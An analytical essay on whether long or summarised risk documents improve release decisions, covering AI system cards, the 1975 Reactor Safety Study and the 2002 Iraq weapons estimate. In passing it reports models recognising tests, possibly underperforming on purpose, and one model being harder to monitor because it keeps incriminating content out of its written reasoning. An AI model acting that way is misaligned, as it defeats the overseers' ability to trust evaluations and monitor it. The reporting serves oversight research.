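# Length of risk documentation and the quality of deployment decisions

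## Which documents does a release decision rest on, and how long are they?

Before an AI model, aircraft, drug or reactor goes into use, someone reads about its risks and decides whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold it. This choice is called a deployment decision, or often a release decision when it concerns an AI model. Risk documentation is everything written about the system's possible harms to prepare for that decision or published along with it. It can be a one-page form or a volume of several hundred pages. People who favour short documents argue that a busy decision-maker will read three pages but not three hundred. Those who favour long ones answer that whoever cut the three hundred pages to three has already made part of the decision. This section starts with AI developers because they publish much of their documentation on the day of release.

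### The documents and their readers

Outsiders are most likely to see the system card, which an AI company publishes with a model to report tests of the model's abilities, safety and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. Company staff write most of the card, but outside testers contribute some passages. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that it drafted its part of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR approved the final wording. Customers, researchers, journalists and regulators read system cards to learn what a particular model can do and how it behaves.

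A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that the company's risk reports cover the overall level of risk from all its models and protections, while a system card covers one new model and how much it changes that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misaligned models that argues through eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. The chapter resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes the safety case, and someone with the power to refuse approval reads it. At Google DeepMind, a designated internal body must approve a documented safety case before any broad deployment, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*,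 a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies.

The remaining three documents are shorter. An executive summary opens a longer document and is for people who may read nothing else, so its writers have to decide which findings those readers need. A decision memo sets out a choice, the evidence and a recommendation. Staff write it for the person or small committee that will decide, and it usually stays inside the organisation. A checklist lists conditions that someone confirms one by one before going ahead, to check whether anyone has skipped a required step.

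The forms blend in practice. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, worked partly like a checklist. For each kind of threat, the company had to determine which level of protection a model required, and it described its tests as ruling a threshold "in" or "out". Version 3.0, from February 2026, keeps thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which needs an argument to support it.

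### From test results to sign-off

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, on April 7, 2026, but kept it from general release. Its system card is therefore unusual, a long public safety document for a product the public could not use. The card's section on the release decision takes up less than three pages.

During training, the model showed early signs of strong general abilities. Anthropic worried that the model could damage the company's own infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) before staff could use an early version widely. The model passed, and staff received it on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance,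 and the release decision depended on this finding.

Anthropic also carried out the formal assessment under its policy. Evaluators ran automated tests on several snapshots of the model, including versions without safeguards. Experts probed the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, and trials with biology graduates measured how much it helped them with dangerous tasks. Under the procedure the card describes, subject experts write up such findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model bears on the latest risk report. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it was less confident about one of them, AI that speeds up AI research, than it had been for any earlier model.

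Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of the cyber findings, and states in a footnote that the decision does not stem from the policy's requirements. This was the most consequential choice in the story, but it has the thinnest record of how it was made. The section includes only the statement "we decided to release the model to a small number of partners". The technical evidence is public in a separate blog post, but Anthropic does not say in the section who weighed it or against what alternatives.

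The decision process was easier to follow two months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three teams that evaluated the model and summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report, which a fourth team, Alignment Stress Testing, then critiqued. According to the card, the report and the critique went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who determined which safety standard the model required. Of all the documents in these two releases, the Capabilities Report is the closest to a decision memo. The public received the card, which is more than 200 pages long. Evidence about how people cope with long cards therefore applies mainly to outsiders, and applies to the decision only to the extent that the deciders work from the same text.

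The card is also only part of the record. To check the risk conclusions for Mythos Preview, a reader needs the February risk report as a baseline, the blog post on cyber abilities, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The *Alignment Risk Update* has the same date as the card but contains its own threat model and evidence.

### Page counts

Companies revise their cards after release, so page counts can change. hugobowne's *Overview*, part of a wiki on the Mythos Preview card, gives the card's length as 244 pages, while the contents list of the revised edition runs to page 245. The starting page of the last listed section is a steadier measure. By that measure, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, is the longest of four cards from 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, which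 succeeded them in September, is about a hundred pages shorter.

| Card | Summary at the front | Last section starts on page | Alignment | Model welfare | Capabilities | Catastrophic-risk and cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | 1 page | 211 | 68 pages | 8 pages | 30 pages | 38 pages |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 1 page | 245 | 91 pages | 39 pages | 15 pages | 38 pages |
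| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | 2 pages | 316 | 119 pages | 34 pages | 56 pages | 54 pages |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | just over 3 pages | 210 | 49 pages | 27 pages | 40 pages | 45 pages |

Between February and June the chapter on alignment grew by 51 pages, partly because it absorbed the subject of honesty, which had previously filled seven pages of its own. Model welfare (whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally) and capabilities (mostly benchmark scores) gained 26 pages each, and the tests tied most closely to catastrophic risk gained 16. At least some of the growth was substantive. In June, 36 of the alignment pages dealt with how far the other results can be trusted. They covered whether the model recognises tests, whether it underperforms on purpose, and whether people can monitor its reasoning. By September the corresponding sections had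 shrunk to 12 pages, but page counts alone can't show whether Anthropic cut repetition or substance.

Over the same summer, the front summary grew from two pages to a little over three while the card got shorter. Each page of summary covered about 160 pages of the card in June and about 65 in September. Total length and summary length are separate choices, and a complaint about one often doesn't apply to the other.

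The June card's executive summary described safeguards that block high-risk work "such as biology and cybersecurity", but it left out a further safeguard, against requests to help develop frontier AI models. Anthropic disclosed that safeguard ten pages after the summary began. The day after release, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, shared the passage as one of the more "eyebrow-raising details" in a 319-page document and credited Jonathon Ready with spotting it. By June 11 Anthropic had changed the safeguard to hand such requests to another model and, in its apps, to notify the user.

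Even regular reviewers do not read everything. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the discussion forum LessWrong, admits that at 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". A later review there, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concentrates on what had changed. Reviewers have little choice because releases follow each other so quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the 5.1 card, and the 5.2 models followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

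OpenAI puts its summary on a separate page. For GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, that page is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which has seven numbered points and a link to the full card. Most of the points report improvements, but the longest reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. The full card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is a web page with no fixed page count. Six days after release, OpenAI made the card more cautious by expanding its account of the limits of the alignment tests and adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

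Google keeps its model cards short by putting material in other documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to model cards for summaries and to separate safety reports, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for full results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, acceptable uses and evaluation approach. This avoids repetition, but the older card may give readers the wrong facts if the newer model behaves differently. Critics had already raised this problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Google published a card for that model that an AI governance expert called meager, a spokesperson promised a fuller report "once per model family", Fortune reported. One critic replied that a version fine-tuned for, say, coding can behave very differently from the model it came from.

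### What makes a release decision good

Length matters only if it changes how well people decide, and that needs a standard. An observer can check four things.

One measure of a decision's quality is whether the decider noticed the decisive findings, meaning the facts that would have changed the decision if known and understood. Experimenters can test this by planting known faults in a document and counting how many the reviewers find. With a real card, nobody has a full list of what reviewers should find, and the decisive fact may not be in the document. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes roughly that complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but it gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed behaviour,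 or in which direction. If cheema is right, somebody could read every page and still not know how much to discount the good results.

False alarms matter as well as hits, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every problem. Suppose a card contains 200 findings, four of them decisive. A reviewer who flags all 200 catches all four but helps nobody. Another who flags ten, including three of the decisive ones, has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of under 4% (7 out of 196). A format that raises the hit rate may also raise the false-alarm rate, and an experiment that reports only hits will then make the format look better than it is.

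Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated official puts the chance of a serious incident at 5% for each of forty releases, about two of them should have one. Measuring calibration requires numerical estimates and many cases. Anthropic described one of the weapons risks from Mythos Preview as "very low but not negligible". That may well be the honest wording, but it gives no number, so nobody could later show that it was miscalibrated.

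The last check is whether an outsider can trace the reasons for the decision. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, tests whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, from the claim to the protections, and from the protections to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the public has a summary of the company's judgement but only part of the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found such a gap in the biology section of Anthropic's November card. He agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but wanted to know what test result would have counted as crossing it. He thinks the company's threshold decisions are based on "vibes" but are usually good anyway.

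Both halves of that verdict can be true, and a harmless release does little to separate them. In an invented example, a careful company releases only models with a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while a careless one accepts 5%. One harmless release raises the odds that a company is the careful one by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and twenty raise them by only about 2.3. One disaster is much stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds of carelessness by five, but the careful company will occasionally have a disaster too. When a company withholds a model, there is even less evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, as with a general release of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

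## Do people judge better when they are given more to read?

A single release reveals little about the judgement behind it, so clearer evidence comes from tasks with known answers, such as predicting races that have already been run. Psychologists vary how much information people receive and measure their accuracy and confidence. In the best-known of these experiments, extra information made people much more confident but hardly more accurate.

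### Horse races, football and a case file

In 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers, people who predict results from horses' past records. According to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, each expert saw a list of 88 variables from a typical racing chart, such as the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse's last race. He chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want to have. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 real past races, whose details the researchers had disguised, once with each set of variables, and gave his confidence as a percentage each time.

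*Additional information*, an online chapter on decision-making, reports that experts picked the winner of ten-horse races 17% of the time, whether they had five, ten or all 40 variables. But their confidence rose with the number of variables. They expected to be right 19% of the time with five, 24% with ten and over 30% with all 40.

Slovic's talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, was mainly about why people depart from policies they mean to follow, which he attributed partly to random error. He used the handicappers as an example. When they judged the same race a second time, they often changed their rankings, and they changed them more when they had more data, according to a passage that Big Al (2020) reposted in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. Slovic also warned there that the flat average was somewhat misleading, because three of the eight experts got worse with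 more information, two got better and three stayed about the same.

Eight people is a very small sample. The design also favours the short list, because each expert chose his own five variables, so everything he received later was less useful by his own ranking. When people decide on an AI model, somebody else usually chooses what goes into the summary. Slovic's result is good evidence that experts gain little from material they consider secondary, but much weaker evidence that a stranger's selection would work as well as their own.

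In three studies, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information (*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*). The psychologist Art Markman describes one of the studies in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games from statistics, without seeing the teams' names. They received six measures of each team's performance in the first round and six more in each of the next four. From the first round to the last, accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while confidence rose from 68% to 79%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't account for their limited ability to use the extra information. Markman adds that having more evidence makes it easier for people to pick out whatever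 fits what they already believe.

A 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp is closer to reading a report. He gave 32 people a case study of a man named Joseph Kidd, divided into four parts that followed his life. The readers were eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. After each part they answered the same kind of questions about Kidd's personality, 25 in all, for which Oskamp had the answers. As they read more, their confidence rose strongly but their accuracy barely changed. Extra facts can even make judgments worse. In the basketball experiments of *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), fans who knew the teams' names earned less from real bets than fans who had only the statistics, yet still believed that the names helped them.

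Other experiments found that more information helped. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, people gave a low and a high estimate that should have enclosed the true value nine times out of ten. Their ranges were too narrow, as is usual in such tests, but with more information the ranges became wider and the predictions more accurate, so overconfidence fell. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies in which people with a more open-minded style of thinking collected more information before making an estimate, and those who collected more did better. The benefit depended on the information being predictive. These participants also sought out the information themselves, whereas Slovic and Tsai gave their participants fixed amounts.

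The CIA chapter may reconcile these results. More detail about factors an analyst has already considered mostly adds confidence, as do facts about factors that have little bearing on the judgement. Analysts become more accurate when they get better values for the few factors that matter, or learn that they were thinking about the problem in the wrong way. According to the chapter, most of what analysts read adds only confidence. If the same is true of system cards, fifty more pages of benchmark scores will do little to improve the decision, but one sentence reporting that the model can tell when it is being tested could change how a reader interprets everything else in the card.

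### Minor risks next to serious ones

Long documents might also distort a judgement by surrounding a serious finding with trivial ones. Psychologists call it the dilution effect when people make less extreme predictions because irrelevant facts accompany the relevant ones. The usual explanation is that people average the strength of the facts when they should add it. For example, if a drug had two side effects rated 9 out of 10 for severity, adding two more rated 2 would make the drug slightly worse but lower the average rating from 9 to 5.5.

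*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested this with real advertising. In one experiment, 804 Americans listened to a commercial for Cymbalta, an antidepressant. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three minor side effects. Those who heard the longer version rated the side effects as less severe, even though they remembered more of the major ones (3.18 on average, against 2.78), so inattention can't explain the result. Pooled over six studies with 2,855 people, the difference in severity ratings was small, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. It disappeared when the experimenters printed the major side effects in large, bold, red type and kept the minor ones in ordinary black.

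These ratings are harder to interpret than predictions of horse races because they have no correct answer. Someone asked how severe a drug's side effects are may reasonably describe the typical one. In several of the experiments, the longer list had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drug, so it is unclear how much it would change a decision.

The evidence seems weaker for the original form of the effect, in which the added facts are wholly irrelevant. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict students' grades and gave some of them useless details, such as that a student described himself as cheerful. The test was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance, and the useless details made no difference. Peters and Rothbart had already argued,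 in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, that the result depends on whether the extra details make a person seem more or less typical of a category. However, *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports that irrelevant information does influence judgements of moral character. The drug experiments are a better guide for risk documentation, because a system card contains few wholly irrelevant facts and many minor ones. Those experiments also suggest that making the serious findings look different from the rest could reduce the effect without any cutting.

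### Planted errors in scientific papers

Scientific peer review is closer to checking a document for problems than predicting a football game is, and medical journals have measured how well it works by planting errors in papers. In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues published a test in which they inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the medical journal was about to print. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report commented on two of them on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number.

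Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers during the study. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found it.

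Training helped reviewers a little, but only temporarily. ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, reports that both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon after the course, but not six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so they may have become harsher as well as more observant. According to a Cochrane review of ten studies, training may slightly improve error detection.

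Both trials show how much specialists miss in a paper of ordinary length that they have time to read, but neither varied the length, so they can't show whether reviewers would catch more in a shorter one. Reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent just under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. If a paper has ten pages, a 300-page system card would take about 60 hours at the same pace, and a reader who spent that long might still miss most of the serious flaws.

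People can also miss most errors when they are asked to look for them. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart study. The study contained 39 contradictions and impossible values, none of them planted. The readers missed 95% of them, and 62% of readers found none. People who spent longer tended to find more, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Many later said they had read for the study's conclusions instead of checking whether the numbers agreed.

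### The odds of catching one finding

Suppose a full report has 300 pages, one of which contains a decisive finding. The reader has time for 60 pages and doesn't know which ones matter, so the chance of reaching the right page is 60/300, or 0.2. If a reader who reaches that page recognises the finding with probability 0.8, the chance of finding and recognising it from the full report alone is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

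If everyone also reads a summary, they have a second route to the finding. The summary's author includes the finding with probability 0.5, and a reader who sees it there understands it with probability 0.9, so this route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the two routes are independent, a reader who uses both misses the finding only when both fail, so the chance of catching it is 1 − (0.84 × 0.55), or about 0.54.

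The summary alone is better than the full report alone if the chance that the author includes such a finding in the summary is more than 0.16/0.9, or about 0.18. If the author includes such findings only one time in ten, the full report is better.

| Case | Full report alone | Summary alone | Both, if independent | Break-even chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pages, summary includes the finding half the time | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
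| 300 pages, summary includes it one time in ten | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 100 pages, summary includes it half the time | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The bar for a summary is low when the report is long, because the reader would have missed most of the report anyway. The bar is three times as high for a 100-page report. It is also higher when the reader can tell from the contents list where to look.

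The 0.8 is realistic only if the report states the finding openly. If readers have to work out the flaw themselves, as in the planted-error trials, 0.3 is a better guess, and their chance of learning about it from the full report is only 0.06. An independent summariser who read all 300 pages with the same skill and passed on every flaw they noticed would raise that chance to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. But companies usually summarise their own reports, and people who made a mistake without noticing it will leave it out of the summary. Readers can then find it only in the full report.

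Independence can fail if, for example, a summary stops people from reading on. If the summary is good, this does little harm, since readers who never open the report still have a 0.45 chance of catching a finding. If the summary is by the author who includes one finding in ten, it does net harm once more than about half of its readers stop there, because on average readers would have caught more without it.

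The two routes may also miss the same findings. An obscure technical result is less likely to appear in the summary, and someone leafing through the report is less likely to notice it. Suppose half of all decisive findings are prominent and half obscure. Readers learn of 80% of the prominent ones and 10% of the obscure ones from the summary, and 28% and 4% from partial reading. The averages are still 0.45 and 0.16, but the chance that at least one route works falls from 0.54 to 0.50, and for an obscure finding it is only 0.14. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, measured this kind of overlap by showing people the same display of letters twice. They found that chance accounted for most misses, but people missed the same target twice more often than chance alone would predict. Reading a risk report is very different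 from searching for a letter T, and the overlap could well be larger.

A summary can also help people read the full report by giving the page number of each finding. If the reader always turns to that page, the combined chance in the first case rises from 0.54 to 0.57. The gain is small because a page reference can't help with findings that the author left out.

Extra readers make more difference. Ten people who each read a different random 60 pages, each with the same 0.16 chance of catching the finding, would together catch it 83% of the time. Real groups do worse, because some problems escape everyone. None of the 260 readers in the heart study noticed that its figures implied a patient with an impossible negative score for heart failure. Still, *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found that when three scientists read the same trial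 reports separately, 62% of the 479 discrepancies on the final list were each spotted by only one of them. The best argument for publishing a long document that no single person will finish is that different readers catch different problems. This explains how one outside reader could find the safeguard that Anthropic had left out of its executive summary in June 2026, although the company had already released the model by then.

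## What is lost when a risk assessment is summarised?

A summary helps a busy reader only if it includes the decisive finding and the doubts about it. In a hypothetical example, testers try forty times to get past a model's filter for dangerous requests and succeed three times. They had only two days, and one of them suspects that a patient attacker would do much better. Their team's write-up gives the 7.5% success rate and mentions the two days, but leaves out the suspicion because the other testers disagreed. The system card then states that the filter stops most attacks, without mentioning the time limit. The executive summary has room for only one line on safeguards, so it gives a better result from another test instead. None of these documents contains a false statement, but the person deciding whether to deploy the model never learns that the filter might fail.

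More is lost each time a summary is itself summarised. If each person who condenses the text has a 0.8 probability of keeping a given qualifier, the qualifier has an 80% chance of surviving one round but only a 41% chance of surviving four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If people also drop unwelcome qualifiers more readily than welcome ones, the final text will be too optimistic as well as too confident.

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published 1958) uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions. Whoever receives a conclusion can't check it and has to decide how far to trust the sender, so much of the power over a decision moves to the people who last saw the evidence. Large organisations can't work any other way, because a chief executive can't read every test transcript. But the people at the top may not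 know how much uncertainty others have absorbed for them. In US intelligence agencies in the early 2000s, for example, the manager who approved a paper often hadn't read the raw reports behind it. One partial remedy is to send the decision-maker a second opinion from people closer to the evidence, as Anthropic did with its Alignment Stress Testing team's critique of the Capabilities Report on Claude Opus 4.6.

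### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how often nuclear power plants would have serious accidents and how much harm these would do. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about sixty people for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. By combining the probabilities, the team could estimate the chance that a reactor's core would melt, although this had never happened in a commercial plant of the kind they studied.

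The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, has a twelve-page executive summary. The summary puts the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicts that the most likely melt would kill nobody. It states that other accidents and natural disasters are about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. With 100 plants running, it puts the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 or more people at one in a million, the same as for a meteor that kills 1,000 people in a US population centre. One table gives an individual's yearly risk of death as one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in five billion for reactors.

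These comparisons include only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explains that the team had no figures on delayed deaths from other kinds of accident, so it left them out for nuclear accidents too. The delayed effects appear on page 10, where the summary predicts 170 extra cancers a year at a probability of one in a million per reactor per year. Most of these would occur over a few decades, and thirty years at that rate would produce about 5,100. There would be fewer than ten early deaths at the same probability, because the summary puts the chance of ten or more at one in three million. Someone who looked only at the graphs of deaths would therefore miss nearly all the people such an accident might kill.

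The summary gives error margins in notes under the graphs, but the text and tables that repeat the most striking numbers give no ranges. The probabilities could be five times higher or lower, so the one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths could be between one in 200,000 and one in five million.

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the regulator with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the regulator set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which included past critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". The group found that the summary conveyed neither the full consequences of an accident nor the uncertainty in the probabilities. They thought it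 had been written to reassure the public, whereas an executive summary should serve a decision-maker who is short of time. Reviewers of the draft had often asked the study's staff to change the label "fatalities" on the graphs to "early fatalities". The staff never did, and the group called this failure to respond "egregious".

The summary also left out some of the study's best work. Lewis and colleagues thought the study ranked the causes of accidents much better than it estimated the total risk. The study found that small coolant leaks, human errors and transients (events that force a reactor to shut down) were important contributors. The summary explains how a loss of coolant or a transient could melt a core, but it doesn't rank them or single out small leaks.

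### A long report that few people could check

Readers could not easily make up for the summary's shortcomings by turning to the full study. It was nearly a foot thick, with a main report of about 150 pages and eleven appendices, and had no index or consecutive page numbers. About thirty pages of one appendix repeated the main report word for word without telling the reader. According to Lewis and colleagues, every reviewer they knew of had serious trouble following a line of thought through the study, which "crippled" many attempts at responsible peer review.

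In one of their examples, the study's staff had answered comments about groundwater by writing that radioactive strontium from an accident would stay well below the permitted level, even in a fairly small river with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, or about 32 billion litres a day. But the study's own figures had more than 100 curies of strontium entering the river each day. That is about three billionths of a curie per litre, which was ten times the limit. A reader could catch the mistake using numbers in the report, but only by finding them and doing the division.

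The long report was also overconfident, so even a faithful summary would have been too. Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it "greatly understated" the margins of error. They blamed thin data, bad statistics and the difficulty of allowing for a single event that disables several systems at once. If three safety systems each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three, the risk is about a hundred times higher. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged several systems in 1975, yet the report didn't treat fire as an important cause of accidents.

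On January 18, 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It accepted that the summary could make readers too confident in the estimates and give them too favourable an impression of reactors compared with other risks. It also stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it kept the method and supported using it more widely. From then on, staff could distribute the summary only with the Lewis review and the new statement.

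By then other people had summarised the summary. The summary had applied the 10,000-fold comparison to accidents that kill large numbers of people, but the regulator's 1975 press release, which Hendrie reproduced in a note, applied it to "fatal accidents" in general. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the presenter Jim Lehrer reduced the study's message to "little or nothing to worry about". Lewis explained on the same programme that his group had found the safety of nuclear power to be less certain than people had thought, but hadn't found nuclear power to be less safe.

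It is hard to say how many decisions the summary distorted. Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the regulator and not the physicist who led the review group, sent an appeal board a staff survey from December 1978. The survey found many mentions of the study but few cases in which it had played a substantial part in licensing, and only three needed another look. However, most of the regulator's letters about the study had failed to explain the uncertainties, and the survey raised the possibility that the study had quieted safety concerns when it shouldn't have. Udall told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that people had also used the study to help pass a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. This suggests that it misled people outside the licensing process more than the engineers within it.

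The lack of a ranking of causes in the summary may have mattered more. Anyone who relied on the summary would have learned more about meteors than about small leaks. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator gave too little weight to transients, small leaks and human errors in both its research and its regulation. In March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a transient at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania left a valve stuck open. Operators misunderstood the loss of coolant that followed, and part of the core melted. A better summary might not have prevented this, since the regulator's own specialists could read the full study.

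### The intelligence estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a national security question. Senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, while Congress was considering authorising a war, and the agencies completed it in less than three weeks. It was about 90 pages long, nearly twice the usual length, and opened with a summary called the Key Judgments. The agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and no substantial stocks of the other weapons. A commission appointed by President Bush reviewed the failure and reported in March 2005. *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, lists the agencies' main assessments and states that they "were all wrong".

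The commission criticised the estimate's summary as well as its length. Busy officials are more likely to read only the Key Judgments when a document is that long, and the Key Judgments had fewer caveats than the body. The length also suggests that plenty of evidence supports the Key Judgments, so a long report can make people trust its summary more, even if they never read the rest and the evidence in it is weak.

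The commission also warned that phrases such as "most agencies believe" can hide which agency knows most about the subject. Most agencies thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the leading centrifuge experts, disagreed, but a count of agencies gave its view no more weight than any other. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets.

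The agencies also issued an unclassified White Paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which removed still more of the doubt. Its opening is similar enough to that of the classified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) to compare the two line by line.

| Classified Key Judgments | Public White Paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes | "Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes |
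| A pointer to the dissent of the State Department's intelligence bureau | Nothing at this point |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes | Nothing at this point |

The change in the third row is the most serious because it turned a statement about how little the agencies could see into one about what Iraq was hiding. The White House released parts of the classified text in July 2003, and an appendix published by the Australian Parliament underlines the words missing from the public version. A Senate committee later concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee also found that the public version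 omitted dissents and, in one case, added threatening language.

Some of these differences may not have come from cutting the estimate. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, points out that a draft of the White Paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had asked for the estimate. The White Paper therefore didn't begin as a summary of the estimate, although the final versions share some wording.

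Even careful readers of the full estimate would have come away with the wrong answer. Nearly all the information on mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The estimate also used another source whom an intelligence agency had already identified as a fabricator. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported that the Senate committee also described "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the old uncertainties forward. This is uncertainty absorption over time instead of up a hierarchy, and it had removed much of the doubt before anyone started writing the summary.

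### Shorter briefs, repeated every day

The commission also compared the estimate with the much shorter articles in the President's Daily Brief, which the president receives each morning. Based on the limited selection it was allowed to see, it judged the daily reports "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate. It argued in *Case Study* that such short articles have little room to express doubt and that their attention-grabbing headlines have no room for it.

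Repetition made this worse, because reports on the same subject kept arriving from very few sources and readers could easily take them for independent confirmation. Suppose an official initially puts the chance that a weapons programme exists at 20%, and each report is three times as likely to arrive if it does than if it doesn't. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to 98%. If all five repeat the same source, the odds should only triple, which gives 43%. To tell these cases apart, the official needs to know where each report came from, and a brief article may not have space for that.

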